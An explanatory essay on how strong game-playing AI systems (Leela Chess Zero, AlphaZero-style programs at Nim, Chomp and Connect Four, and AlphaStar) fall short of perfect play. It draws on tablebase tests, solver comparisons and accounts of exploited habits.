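Karlson Pfannschmidt, who worked on one of the first networks with this output, wrote in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* that with suitable settings, users would "most likely see much less shuffling in won positions". Users who followed the output's introduction in mid-2020 thought it helped a great deal but did not solve the problem completely. These are impressions rather than counts of wasted moves, so they are better evidence that the output reduces shuffling than of how much it does so.

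### Ugly games or lost points

Leela's developers and users disagreed about whether the endgames needed fixing. In the 2020 discussion *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, Dietrich Kappe, who had trained special endgame networks for Leela, asked whether the aim was better results or better aesthetics. He thought that "endgame results are quite good already, the games are just ugly".

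Guillaume Le Blanc, another participant, agreed. He argued that ratings depend on points rather than captured pieces and that earlier attempts to make the endgames prettier had weakened Leela's play. He cited tests that started from positions with different numbers of pieces, in which neither side used tablebases. In one, a recent Leela network examined one position per move and did better against Stockfish in openings and endgames than in middlegames. He ran his own test from positions with 6 to 16 pieces, allowing Leela 1,000 positions per move and Stockfish a million, and found a weaker version of the same trend. He conceded that Leela had trouble in endgames with queens.

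Warren Smith doubted that a test with one position per move reveals much about normal play, because Leela's problem might lie in its search. Other critics pointed to wins that Leela had missed. The user Jack Lo tested the engines on 100 endgame puzzles. Stockfish 11 solved 97, while Leela solved 64 with an older network and 74 with a recent one. Le Blanc replied that puzzles favour deep calculation of a single solution, whereas many practical endgames need a plan. That explains some of the gap, but a program that fails a quarter of such puzzles will also miss some wins in games.

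Jack Lo's other evidence came from the final of season 17 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where Leela beat Stockfish. He listed five drawn games in which both engines evaluated Leela, playing White, as having a large advantage. Winning them would have doubled Leela's five-win margin in the match. Both engines could have been wrong, however, so their agreement does not prove that the positions were won.

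An endgame that looks won can be a draw, as happened in a game discussed in 2018 in the thread where Brausch later posted his own. One user called Leela's failure to beat a program named Pedone "disgusting". Another looked up the final phase, in which Leela had a rook and a pawn against a bishop, in a tablebase and found that it was a draw. The first user replied that he had meant an earlier position, where Leela should have avoided a trade of pieces. The tablebase result for the later position doesn't show whether he was right about the earlier one.

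Smith pointed to a TCEC game in which Leela gave up its queen in a position that was probably drawn both before and after the move. By a tablebase's standard this was no mistake, but it left a fallible opponent almost no chance to go wrong. Kappe's defence is weakest here, because such a move can lose half a point against an imperfect player without changing the result under perfect play. Smith suggested that Leela should also train against weaker opponents, by playing games in which the two sides have different amounts of time.

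Some users preferred to let another program finish the game. Scorpio, a chess program that also uses neural networks, switched to a conventional search once nine pieces were left. Jack Lo tested Goratschin, which combines Leela with Stockfish, and it solved 95 of the 100 puzzles. Goratschin's developer, Peter Feldtmann, suspected that Stockfish had overruled Leela on most of them, and Lo confirmed that he had seen this.

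### Leela against endgame tablebases

For positions with few pieces, a tablebase shows whether Leela's moves lose points or only lengthen the game. Haque, Wei and Müller's *On the Road to Perfection?* (2022) tested Leela on nine types of ending with three or four pieces, counting the kings. It used every legal position in which the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million. Haque's 2021 thesis of the same title also covers 830,716 positions with a king, queen and rook against a king and queen, from a 1 per cent random sample of that ending.

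The table shows the percentage of positions in which Leela made a mistake. Leela chose one move in each position, and only game-losing blunders counted as mistakes. The strong network was the best of its series up to May 2021, and the weak one came from the same series after 60 updates from random play.

| Visits per move | Weak network, four pieces | Strong network, four pieces | Strong network, five pieces |
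|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy network alone) | 9.99 | 0.23 | 1.86 |
| 400 | 0.83 | 0.0035 | 0.086 |
| 800 | 0.56 | 0.0012 | 0.052 |
| 1,600 | 0.39 | 0.0004 | 0.028 |

These results support Kappe's view for the simplest endings. With 1,600 visits, the strong network made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions. Even without a search, it made no mistakes with a king and rook against a king, the ending that took 49 moves in Brausch's game.

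The five-piece ending was much harder, although Haque chose it partly because it contains difficult positions. Without a search, the strong network spoiled 5.2 per cent of the draws and 1.1 per cent of the wins.

The test counted any move that kept the win as correct, however long it delayed the mate, so it did not measure shuffling. The last 49 moves of Brausch's game would all have counted as correct. Haque and colleagues do not say how often Leela would reach the fifty-move limit.

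Leela's error rates suggest that long detours carry some risk. With 400 visits, Leela spoiled 0.04 per cent of the won five-piece positions. If that rate applied independently to every move, 100 extra moves would spoil about 4 per cent of the wins. This estimate is rough, because tablebase positions differ from those in real games and Leela normally makes many more visits in a tournament.

Without search, the policy network made the most mistakes in positions whose distance from mate is rare in the tablebase, even when the mate was only a few moves away. This may be distribution shift, but Haque and colleagues did not count the positions in the training games. A search of 400 visits corrected most of the mistakes in positions with a short mate.

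### When the search replaces a correct move

In a few positions, search made Leela's play worse. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the policy network alone chose a correct move, but searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 visits all chose a wrong one. These were about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 visits. The five-piece sample contained another 27 such positions, although it was only a twenty-fifth the size.

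In one of the 19, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and it is White's turn. White wins by pushing the pawn to d4. Both pawns then race to promote, and White's promotes first. After Black promotes too, White's queen gives two checks that drive the black king along the first row, where the black queen also stands. A third check along that row forces the king aside, and White takes the queen.

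The policy network gave the pawn push a slightly higher prior (0.356) than the king move Kb3 (0.348), which only draws. The value network rated the king move higher, at 0.146 to 0.105. It also rated positions along the winning line as close to a draw until the final check on White's eighth move, where its estimate reached 0.99. A short search didn't reach that check, so it averaged only the low estimates. At about 2,200 visits, the search reached enough positions beyond the check for the average to jump, and from 2,700 visits on, Leela chose the pawn push.

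A club player can see that each pawn needs five moves to promote and that White moves first. The three checks at the end are harder to see, but they are a standard trick. The position is therefore a good candidate for an example of brittle competence, at least when Leela has to move after a short search.

The search stayed on wrong moves much longer in a five-piece position where White's king was in check. The policy network's top move was to block the check with the rook, which wins. The search selected the same move for the first 36 visits, then switched to king moves that only draw. It did not return to a winning move until after 80,187 visits, fifty times the largest budget in the main test.

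A correct prior does little to prevent mistakes in such cases, because its influence shrinks as the number of visits grows, while the value network makes the same error across the positions that follow a move. In the cases Haque and colleagues examined, a much longer search eventually found the right move.

In the talk *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Müller says that programs of this type are clearly not close to perfect play. That seems too harsh for Leela in four-piece endings, where it failed in fewer than one position in 200,000. His judgment is fairer for larger endings and for the Go endgames that KataGo got wrong.

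### Leela and Stockfish since 2020

Stockfish has since added a small neural network to evaluate positions. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Stockfish 15.1 with a newer version of Leela, 0.29. Without a search, Leela spoiled 1.32 per cent of the won positions and 1.07 per cent of the drawn ones, while Stockfish spoiled 1.47 and 1.67 per cent. Leela was better in most of the four-piece endings and Stockfish in most of the five-piece ones.

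Some of these mistakes would surprise a human player. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, Leela's network spoiled 10,633 wins, and in about half of them White was attacking the pawn. When Sadmine and colleagues retested four sets of positions with a search of 400 positions, both programs made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish. However, the researchers had set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, well below its full strength, and it normally examines millions of positions. The study is therefore better evidence about the two networks than about how the programs play in a match.

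Stockfish has usually had the edge in matches. After Leela won season 17 of TCEC, Stockfish won the rematch in season 18 by 53.5 to 46.5, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. In September 2025 Leela won a 100-game blitz match, as Uski (2025) reports in *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match*. It was a bonus event without prepared openings, and 99 games were draws. Leela won the other game because Stockfish ran out of time in a position it was winning. One participant had heard that Stockfish spent its last second and a half using a tablebase to extend its planned line to checkmate, but he stressed that this was hearsay.

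Leela repeatedly held Stockfish to a draw at high speed, but a one-point win is no evidence that Leela is stronger. The match also does not show how well Leela now finishes won endgames, because Stockfish should have won the only decisive game.

The largest recent sample is RamaChess' *Stockfish 18 vs Leela*, an undated archive of 968 games from Chess.com's computer championship. The games were probably played after September 2025, when forum users were still analysing with Stockfish 17.1. Stockfish won 262, Leela won 100 and 606 were draws, which puts Stockfish about 59 Elo points ahead. That lead covers whole games, so weaker endgame play by Leela could account for all, some or none of it.

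## AlphaZero-style programs at Nim, Chomp and Connect Four: strong play without the rule for perfect play

Tablebases can check Leela's moves only when few pieces are left on the board. In some simpler games, a solver or even a short calculation gives the correct move in every position. Researchers have trained AlphaZero-style programs on three of these games, Nim, Chomp and Connect Four, and compared the programs' moves with the exact solutions.

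### Nim and its solution

In Nim, two players take turns choosing one of several heaps and removing one or more counters from it. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, which means both players have the same moves available in any position. Chess is not impartial, because each player can move only their own pieces.

Charles Bouton published a complete solution to Nim in 1901. It relies on a number called the nim-sum. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one below the other, the nim-sum has a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 in every other column. The player to move can win unless the nim-sum is zero, in which case that player loses against perfect play.

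Here is the calculation for heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum: 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is 2, so the player to move can win by making the middle column even and leaving the other columns unchanged. Changing the middle digit of the 4 or the 5 would mean adding counters, which the rules forbid. The only winning move is therefore to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves the opponent with heaps of 1, 4 and 5 and a nim-sum of zero.

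Every move changes exactly one heap, so it changes the parity of at least one column. A player who moves from a nim-sum of zero therefore always leaves a nonzero nim-sum. The opponent can then restore zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns. This always makes the heap smaller, so it is a legal move. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

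Changing a heap by one counter can reverse the result. The player to move loses with heaps of 1, 4 and 5, but wins with heaps of 1, 4 and 4 by taking the heap of 1 and then copying the opponent's moves on the two equal heaps.

### Why the rule is hard to learn from results

Each column of the nim-sum depends on parity, meaning whether the number of 1s in that column is odd or even. In the simplest case, every heap has one counter, and the player to move wins if the number of heaps is odd and loses if it is even. Someone who could see every heap but one, and did not know whether that last heap was still there, would know nothing about the result. In chess, someone who could see most of the board could usually make a good guess, for example because one side was a queen ahead.

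Neural networks usually learn in small steps, picking up a feature that helps a little and then refining it. But counting only some of the heaps doesn't help at all with parity if every combination of heaps is equally common.

Self-play adds wrong answers to the training data. The value network learns from the results of games, and early in training both sides play almost at random, so the player who should have lost often wins. Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, gives a formula for how quickly the signal fades. Suppose each of L moves goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and every error hands the win to the other player. The player who should win then does so with probability

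1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2ε)ᴸ

If one move in ten goes wrong and the game lasts 16 moves, the probability is 51.4 per cent. The formula gives too low a figure for real Nim, where only the player who is winning can make a mistake. If that leaves eight moves that can go wrong, the probability is 58 per cent, which is still a weak signal.

### Training on five, six and seven heaps

Bei Zhou and Søren Riis tested how much this matters in practice in *Impartial Games* (first released in 2022 and published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026). They wrote an AlphaZero-style program and trained it separately on three boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the next added a heap of 11, and the largest added another of 13. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input as a sequence, here a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each one already taken and a −1 between heaps.

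Zhou and Riis measured how often the policy network's top-ranked move was a winning move, and how often the value network gave won positions a positive value and lost positions a negative value.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Visits per move | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | far better than random moves | 90% correct |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | smaller advantage | just over 60% correct |
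| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about the same as random moves | about 50% correct |

The program's rating against its own earlier versions rose quickly on five heaps and more slowly on six. On seven heaps it stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training. The networks still got better at predicting the search and game results they were trained on, but they did not become good at finding winning moves.

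Won positions are much more common than lost ones, so a value network can score well without learning the rule. By the nim-sum, only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that rated every position as won would also be 90 per cent correct. The trained network correctly rated some positions as lost, but its score is weak evidence that it had learned the rule. On seven heaps, if the 10,000 test positions were a fair sample, rating every position as won would have been correct about 94 per cent of the time, compared with the network's 50 per cent.

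Zhou and Riis replaced both networks with lookup tables that stored a separate entry for every position, to find out whether the networks or the training method was at fault. On five heaps, the tables chose a winning move about 80 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as the policy network. Self-play and search can therefore produce useful training data on a small board, but the policy network learned poorly from it.

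However, the table's estimates of who was winning were no better than the value network's. That is odd if parity is the obstacle, because judging a position requires the nim-sum as much as choosing a move does. The large share of won positions may obscure a difference.

In another control experiment, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time and so run out of moves last. The program learned this within ten rounds, so a programming error or the way the network received the board probably didn't cause the failure in ordinary Nim. But the experiment doesn't single out parity as the cause, because the new game is easier in several ways when the best move is always to take one counter.

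### Winning moves that the search ignored

The networks misled the search in some positions, such as one with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The two 5s cancel out, and 1 and 3 have a nim-sum of 2, so the winning move cuts the 9 to 2. The policy network instead gave a prior of 97.4 per cent to cutting the 9 to 1.

The value network correctly rated the position after this move as almost certainly lost, so the search should have shifted to other moves. Yet it tried the winning move only once in 65,536 visits and about nine times in 4.2 million. A good value from the first visit would have led the search to try the move more often, so the value network probably misjudged the position after the winning move as well.

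No more than 2,880 positions can arise from this one. A program that checked them all, starting with the empty board, would have found the winning move with a tiny fraction of the search's effort. The search used almost all of its time on losing moves.

With enough visits, the search overcame a bad prior in a position with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10. The winning move takes the whole heap of 10, which leaves a pair of 3s that cancel out and the same 1, 4 and 5 as in the worked example. The policy network favoured taking three counters from the 10, and the value network wrongly rated taking nine as good. The winning move received 0.29 per cent of the first 1,024 visits, but 53.7 per cent after 65,536 and 99.1 per cent after 4.2 million. During training, however, the program made only 60 visits per move on this board.

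At the start of the seven-heap game, the networks gave almost no guidance. The three winning moves are to cut the 9 to 6, the 11 to 4 or the 13 to 2. (The paper lists a wrong move for the heap of 9.) The policy network gave all 49 legal moves similar priors, and the value network rated the resulting positions close to zero. After 4.2 million visits, the winning moves on the 11 and the 13 had received 1.15 and 0.65 per cent of the visits, each less than the 2 per cent it would have received from an even split.

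This helps to explain why training stalled. With 100 visits and 49 moves, the search could visit each move only about twice, and it had no reliable values to compare. The policy network therefore learned from visit counts that contained little information about which moves were good.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, while an expert finds the best move in every position that can legally arise. A champion may be able to steer the game into familiar positions without ever being tested in others.

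They illustrate this with a Nim board that has one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The winning first move takes both counters from the heap of 2. After that, every move removes one heap, so the players' choices no longer affect the result. A program could become a champion on this board by memorizing a single move. An expert would also have to know that with 57 heaps of 1, the right move takes only one counter from the heap of 2, and that with 56, it takes both.

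AlphaZero's success in chess and Go is mostly evidence of strength from the normal starting position. The Nim ratings are weaker evidence of even that, because the Nim program played only against its own earlier versions, which may have had the same blind spots.

Boards with several large heaps also make it harder for a program to be a champion without being an expert. After the program leaves a nim-sum of zero, the opponent can choose from dozens of replies, and the program must be able to answer each one correctly.

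### Showing the network two positions

Riis proposes giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. The previous position can make the best move much easier to find, even though the current heaps in Nim contain everything that affects the result.

Suppose the program has left its opponent heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero. The opponent cuts the 5 to 4, which changes the binary number 101 to 100 and so flips the digit in the 1s column. The program can restore zero by flipping the same digit in another heap, for example by cutting the 3 to 2. It can find this move without counting the 1s in a column across all the heaps. It needs only to compare the old and new sizes of the heap the opponent changed, then look for another heap where flipping the same digit removes counters.

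Riis's experiment used 20 heaps of up to 15 counters each. He generated a million examples by having a perfect player move to a nim-sum of zero and then making a random move for the opponent. The network had to find a winning reply, and the training data listed all of them. A network that saw only the current position stayed at about 8 per cent correct, roughly the level of random moves. A network of the same design that also saw the position before the opponent's random move reached 54 per cent after 23 passes through the data, 99 per cent after 67 and more than 99.99 per cent after 178.

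The first network's failure is strong evidence that parity itself is hard to learn, since its training data contained no wrong answers. The two-position network's success is more limited. In every example, the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so the opponent's change equalled the nim-sum of the current position. The network could therefore learn to cancel the opponent's change without learning to calculate a nim-sum.

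A self-play program would first have to reach a nim-sum of zero on its own, which it would do only by luck at the start of training. Riis does not claim that self-play would discover the method.

He also tested a remedy that needs only the current position. The program plays a few quick games from that position in which both sides follow a fixed rule. Under the simplest rule, each side always takes one counter, so the number of moves equals the number of counters. The winner therefore shows whether that number is odd or even, which gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Three more rules, which take 2, 4 or 8 counters at a time where possible, provide the other digits.

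A network that had learned to imitate the four rules correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost. With only the first rule, it got 76.8 per cent right. Here, too, the designer used the known solution to choose the rules. The experiment shows that a suitable set of simulated games can supply the nim-sum, but not how a program could find such a set by itself.

### Connect Four and Chomp

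Kong, Ram and Yu (July 2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested AlphaZero-style programs on two other games that have exact solvers. In one of them, Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to get four of their own in a line wins. Because each player has their own discs, the game is not impartial, so it can be used to test whether the gap between strong and perfect play also appears without the nim-sum.

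Chomp is an impartial game played on a rectangular grid. Each move removes one square together with all squares below it and to its right, and the player who has to take the poisoned top-left square loses. Computers can solve Chomp on small boards, but mathematicians have not found a simple general rule for the winning moves on rectangular boards.

Kong and colleagues trained each version of the program three times and checked every move in 60 of its games against itself. In Chomp, a move was correct if it left the opponent in a lost position. The researchers ignored moves from lost positions, where no correct move exists. In Connect Four, the solver rated moves by result and speed, so a correct move had to win as quickly as possible or delay a loss as long as possible.

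The programs were also tested on positions reached by random moves. One version of the Chomp program received the three most recent positions as input, as Riis proposed, and another version of each program received extra training from the solver.

| Game | Version | Correct moves in games | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
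| Connect Four | With solver training | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With three positions | 48.3% | 0 of 60 | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver training | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With three positions | 46.3% | 0 of 60 | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver training | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

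The standard programs gave up winning positions early. In Connect Four, they usually made their first mistake in the first two moves. In Chomp, their first move was wrong in every game on both boards.

Every mistake the researchers counted in Chomp was a blunder that gave the opponent a won position. The Connect Four figures also include less serious mistakes. In one published 39-move game, eight of the standard program's moves count as mistakes. Five of them changed the result under perfect play, starting with the first disc, which went into the sixth column instead of the centre and turned a won position into a lost one. The other three only delayed a win or sped up a loss.

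The standard programs played better once the games became simpler. In the published game on the 10 × 11 Chomp board, the first three moves were all wrong, but every later move from a won position was right. With fewer squares left, the search could probably reach the end of the game and no longer had to rely on the value network.

Adding earlier positions didn't help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues point out that a move in Nim changes a single heap, while a move in Chomp can cut across many rows and columns, so comparing two boards doesn't reveal a simple change to cancel. The method also couldn't have prevented the mistakes on the first move, when there is no earlier position.

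These programs had very little training. The Chomp programs played 7,000 games against themselves and the Connect Four programs 14,000, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess. Kong and colleagues describe the standard programs as strong but report no matches against people or other programs. The programs were far from perfect after this short training run, but the results don't show whether the same method would still fail after a long one.

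### What training on the solver's moves changed

For the version with solver training, the researchers added a third term to AlphaZero's training loss. This term penalized the policy network for giving a low probability to moves the solver rated best. Self-play, the search and the training of the value network did not change.

On the larger Chomp board, the program played 60 games against itself without a mistake, but it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves. It seems to play whole games well without yet being able to find the right move in any position, although the sample is small and the program faced only itself. On the smaller board, it chose correctly in all 34 random positions but made mistakes in 26 of its 60 games.

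Play at Connect Four improved less. The first mistake came after about five correct moves on average, up from about one, but the longest run of correct moves in a game stayed at about 17.

The gains suggest that the network could represent much better play than it had learned from self-play alone, and that the training data was at least part of the problem. Wrong game results don't seem to be the whole explanation, however, because play improved with solver training even though the results became a less reliable guide to who should have won. In the standard Connect Four program's games, a player went on to win from 14.4 per cent of the positions that the solver rated as lost. With solver training the figure was 17.4 per cent, and on the smaller Chomp board it rose from 3.1 to 14.0 per cent.

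The experiment is more useful for diagnosing the programs' weakness than for fixing it. Solver training is of little use for games that nobody has solved, and if a solver exists, a program could just play its moves.

### Learned associations and abstract rules

Zhou and Riis conclude that AlphaZero-style programs learn by association, picking up patterns that tend to go with winning, and fail when the best move depends on an abstract rule that those patterns don't reveal. In a statement from Queen Mary University of London, Riis says that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle". Their paper suggests combining neural networks with a separate part for logical operations, or letting a program carry out calculations before it moves, as a person might work out a nim-sum on paper.

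The five-heap example supports this. The board had only a few thousand positions, yet the program confidently cut the heap of 9 to 1 when it should have cut it to 2. A player who knew the rule would not have made that mistake. The program had probably learned that large cuts to the last heap often win, but not what determines the exact size of the cut.

But Zhou and Riis chose Nim because they expected it to be hard. Other work had already shown that neural networks struggle to learn parity, so a failure at Nim is weak evidence about games with a different structure. They also tested only one kind of network, which treats the heaps as an ordered sequence although their order makes no difference. They say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim.

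Riis proves that if the number of layers is fixed and the weights stay within a fixed range and precision, no network of reasonable size can play perfectly from the current position alone as the number of heaps grows. This limit does not apply to networks whose weights or thresholds can grow with the number of heaps, which can represent parity. For the seven-heap board, a failure to learn the rule is therefore a better explanation than an inability to represent it.

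Chomp also provides some evidence in the other direction, because self-play led the standard program to moves that follow a simple rule. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This leaves one row and one column of equal length, which work like two equal heaps in Nim, and the first player then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other side. In the published games on the 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, the standard program played this way from start to finish. But there is only one game per board, and the opponent removed a single square each time, so the program may have learned a sequence of moves rather than the general rule.

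These failures may not be brittle competence, since that requires a weaker player who would handle the position correctly. Someone who had learned the nim-sum would do so easily, but someone who had only played many games, as the program had, would probably not discover it. Copying the opponent's moves when there are two equal heaps is a fairer test, because an untaught beginner might find that strategy.

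In chess, parity usually matters only in special endgame positions where having to move is a disadvantage and the players count their spare moves. *Impartial Games* includes a chess position built to work like a Nim game with heaps of 3 and 2. Leela's policy network gave 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one. But the value network gave White a 90.3 per cent chance of winning after the correct move, and the search ranked that move higher after only three visits. A short search was enough because one of Leela's two networks evaluated the position correctly, whereas both had failed in seven-heap Nim.

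Such positions are rare in ordinary games of chess and Go, which is one reason the Nim results are compatible with superhuman play in those games. Queen Mary University of London's statement also says that the results do not diminish what self-play programs have achieved there. The Go positions most like Nim are late endgames in which a player has to combine the values of separate areas exactly. KataGo lost winning positions of this kind to the exact solver.

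## AlphaStar and Pong agents: habits that fail when the opponent does something new

In several of the Leela and Nim positions, a long enough search replaced the policy network's first choice. Many programs that play video games act directly from a trained network, with no search to correct it. If training has given the network a bad habit, an opponent who notices it can exploit it repeatedly. DeepMind's AlphaStar lost a live game of StarCraft II in this way in January 2019. Programs that play the much simpler Atari game Pong tend to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and they play worse when that paddle stands still.

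### Ten wins and a live defeat

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They can see only the parts of the map where they have units or buildings. Workers gather resources, which players spend on more workers, buildings and fighting units. A player who loses every building loses the game. The game runs in real time, so players have to manage an economy and direct an army at once.

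According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program first learned StarCraft II by imitating human games, then improved through games between many versions of itself. During the 14 days of this second stage, a single version could play the equivalent of 200 years of games. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, and a week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. Both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, in every match. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players, while TLO normally plays a different race.

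DeepMind revealed these results in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa played one more game, against a new version of AlphaStar, and won. According to The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision*, AlphaStar had a large army on its way to MaNa's base when MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base and began to do some damage. AlphaStar turned its whole army around, and MaNa flew his units away as soon as it arrived. When the army set out again, the units came back. This repeated until MaNa had built an army strong enough to beat AlphaStar's.

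Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) also describes AlphaStar being lured back repeatedly, but says Stalkers, a basic ground unit, carried out the raids. The match report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) attributes MaNa's win to careful scouting and an army of Immortals, which overpowered AlphaStar's mass of Stalkers. In a comment below the report, one viewer identifies the raiding ship as a warp prism, a flying transport, and says AlphaStar was well ahead in income and army size before it got stuck responding to the raids. These accounts are compatible if the raids gave MaNa time to build his Immortals.

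StarCraft II has no solver, so no one can prove that AlphaStar lost from a winning position. It is easier to show that a weaker human would have handled the raids. The Escapist points out that AlphaStar could have left a few units at home, built fixed defences or a flying unit or two, or carried on and attacked MaNa's base.

AlphaStar's weights stay fixed during a game, but its network has a memory that carries information forward from earlier play. It could therefore have responded differently to a repeated raid than to the first one, if training had rewarded it for doing so. The Escapist is thus only partly right to blame AlphaStar's inability to learn during a game.

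### Fast hands and odd decisions

AlphaStar had also made strange decisions in the games it won. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* mentions that it put too many workers on the same minerals, damaged its own army with its Disruptors and attacked defenders on high ground. At least the extra workers may have been a sound choice, since DeepMind lists them among the strategies that emerged in training, as a way of strengthening the economy.

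The attacks are harder to judge because AlphaStar could win fights that a human with the same army would have lost. Scientific American reports that critics called the December matches unfair. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent. But Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that MaNa's fastest bursts of actions came early in the game, when he switched between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came in combat and consisted of precise commands.

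Korzekwa also compared peak action rates over five seconds. AlphaStar reached almost 500 actions a minute or more in every game it won against MaNa. In games between human professionals, the peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350, although it was often hard to separate combat orders from others. He concludes that speed probably decided the matches. If so, the ten wins are weaker evidence of good planning than they seem, since excellent unit control could make up for a poor decision to attack.

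### Camera, training time or an old flaw

The version that lost had to move a camera around the map, as humans do, whereas earlier versions received information about every visible unit at once. It had also trained for less time, only seven days.

Korzekwa suspects these differences were the main causes. The new version seemed less likely to split its army, perhaps because it could no longer see two distant groups at once. It had trained for about as long as the versions that played TLO, and those lost 94 per cent of their training games against the versions that beat MaNa.

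The camera may explain why AlphaStar sent its whole army home instead of part of it. But it doesn't fully explain the failure, because AlphaStar reacted to the raids. DeepMind also estimated that the camera version was almost as strong as one without a camera.

The other possibility is that all the versions had flaws like this and MaNa needed a few games to find one. Korzekwa found some support for this in games from the summer of 2019, when DeepMind let AlphaStar play anonymously on StarCraft II's public ranking system. Opponents that players believed were AlphaStar trapped themselves behind their own buildings, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using tactics that weren't working. But these versions also had to use a camera, and DeepMind had not said how long it had trained them. It is hard to choose between the explanations based on one live game.

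### Training opponents to find weaknesses

In November 2019, DeepMind published a more elaborate training method. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) explains that simple self-play can go in circles when strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A program that practises only against its latest version may keep switching between the three and forget how to beat strategies it met earlier. DeepMind (2019) compares this to rock-paper-scissors, with three types of StarCraft unit in place of the hand signs.

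The remedy was a league of agents with different roles. The main agents, one for each race, had to become good all-round players. They played against themselves and against saved copies of every kind of agent in the league. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. If flying a transport in and out of the base beats the main agent every time, a main exploiter doesn't need to learn anything else, and the main agent will keep losing until it finds a defence. League exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the league as a whole. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the stage at which they imitated humans, so that they would look for new weaknesses instead of refining old tricks.

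A main agent also has to meet a successful exploiter often enough to learn from it. The league therefore picked past opponents with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p determines how strongly the league favours difficult opponents. Suppose a main agent wins 95 per cent of its games against each of 99 past players but only 10 per cent against an exploiter. If the league picked all 100 equally often, the agent would meet the exploiter in 1 game in 100 and could ignore it while still winning 94 per cent of its games. With p at 2, the exploiter's weight is 0.9² = 0.81 and the other players' weights add up to 99 × 0.05² ≈ 0.25. The agent now meets the exploiter in about 77 per cent of these games, so it can no longer do well without fixing the weakness.

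Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the exploiters contributed in a smaller experiment with shorter training, only Protoss players and a single map. The last column shows how well the whole league holds up against the others, which indicates how hard it is to exploit.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
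| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The main agents trained in the full league are rated 284 Elo points higher than those trained without exploiters, which corresponds to winning about 84 per cent of games between them. Training with exploiters therefore made the agents stronger overall as well as harder to exploit.

Another comparison shows how a rating can hide a weakness. Agents that trained only against their current selves reached a rating of 1519, almost the same as the 1540 of agents that also practised against past players. But they won an average of only 46 per cent of games against the past version they found hardest to beat, compared with 71 per cent for the others.

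### The weaknesses that remained

The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. DeepMind then tested the three main agents in anonymous games on the public ranking system. The agents had to view the game through a camera and had a stricter limit on how fast they could act. The final versions won 61 of 90 games, and their ratings put them above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

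Vinyals and colleagues say that this test does not directly measure whether someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. MaNa lost five games to AlphaStar before he won, but players on the ranking system did not know who their opponent was. A player who got only one such game had little chance to find a habit and exploit it in a later game.

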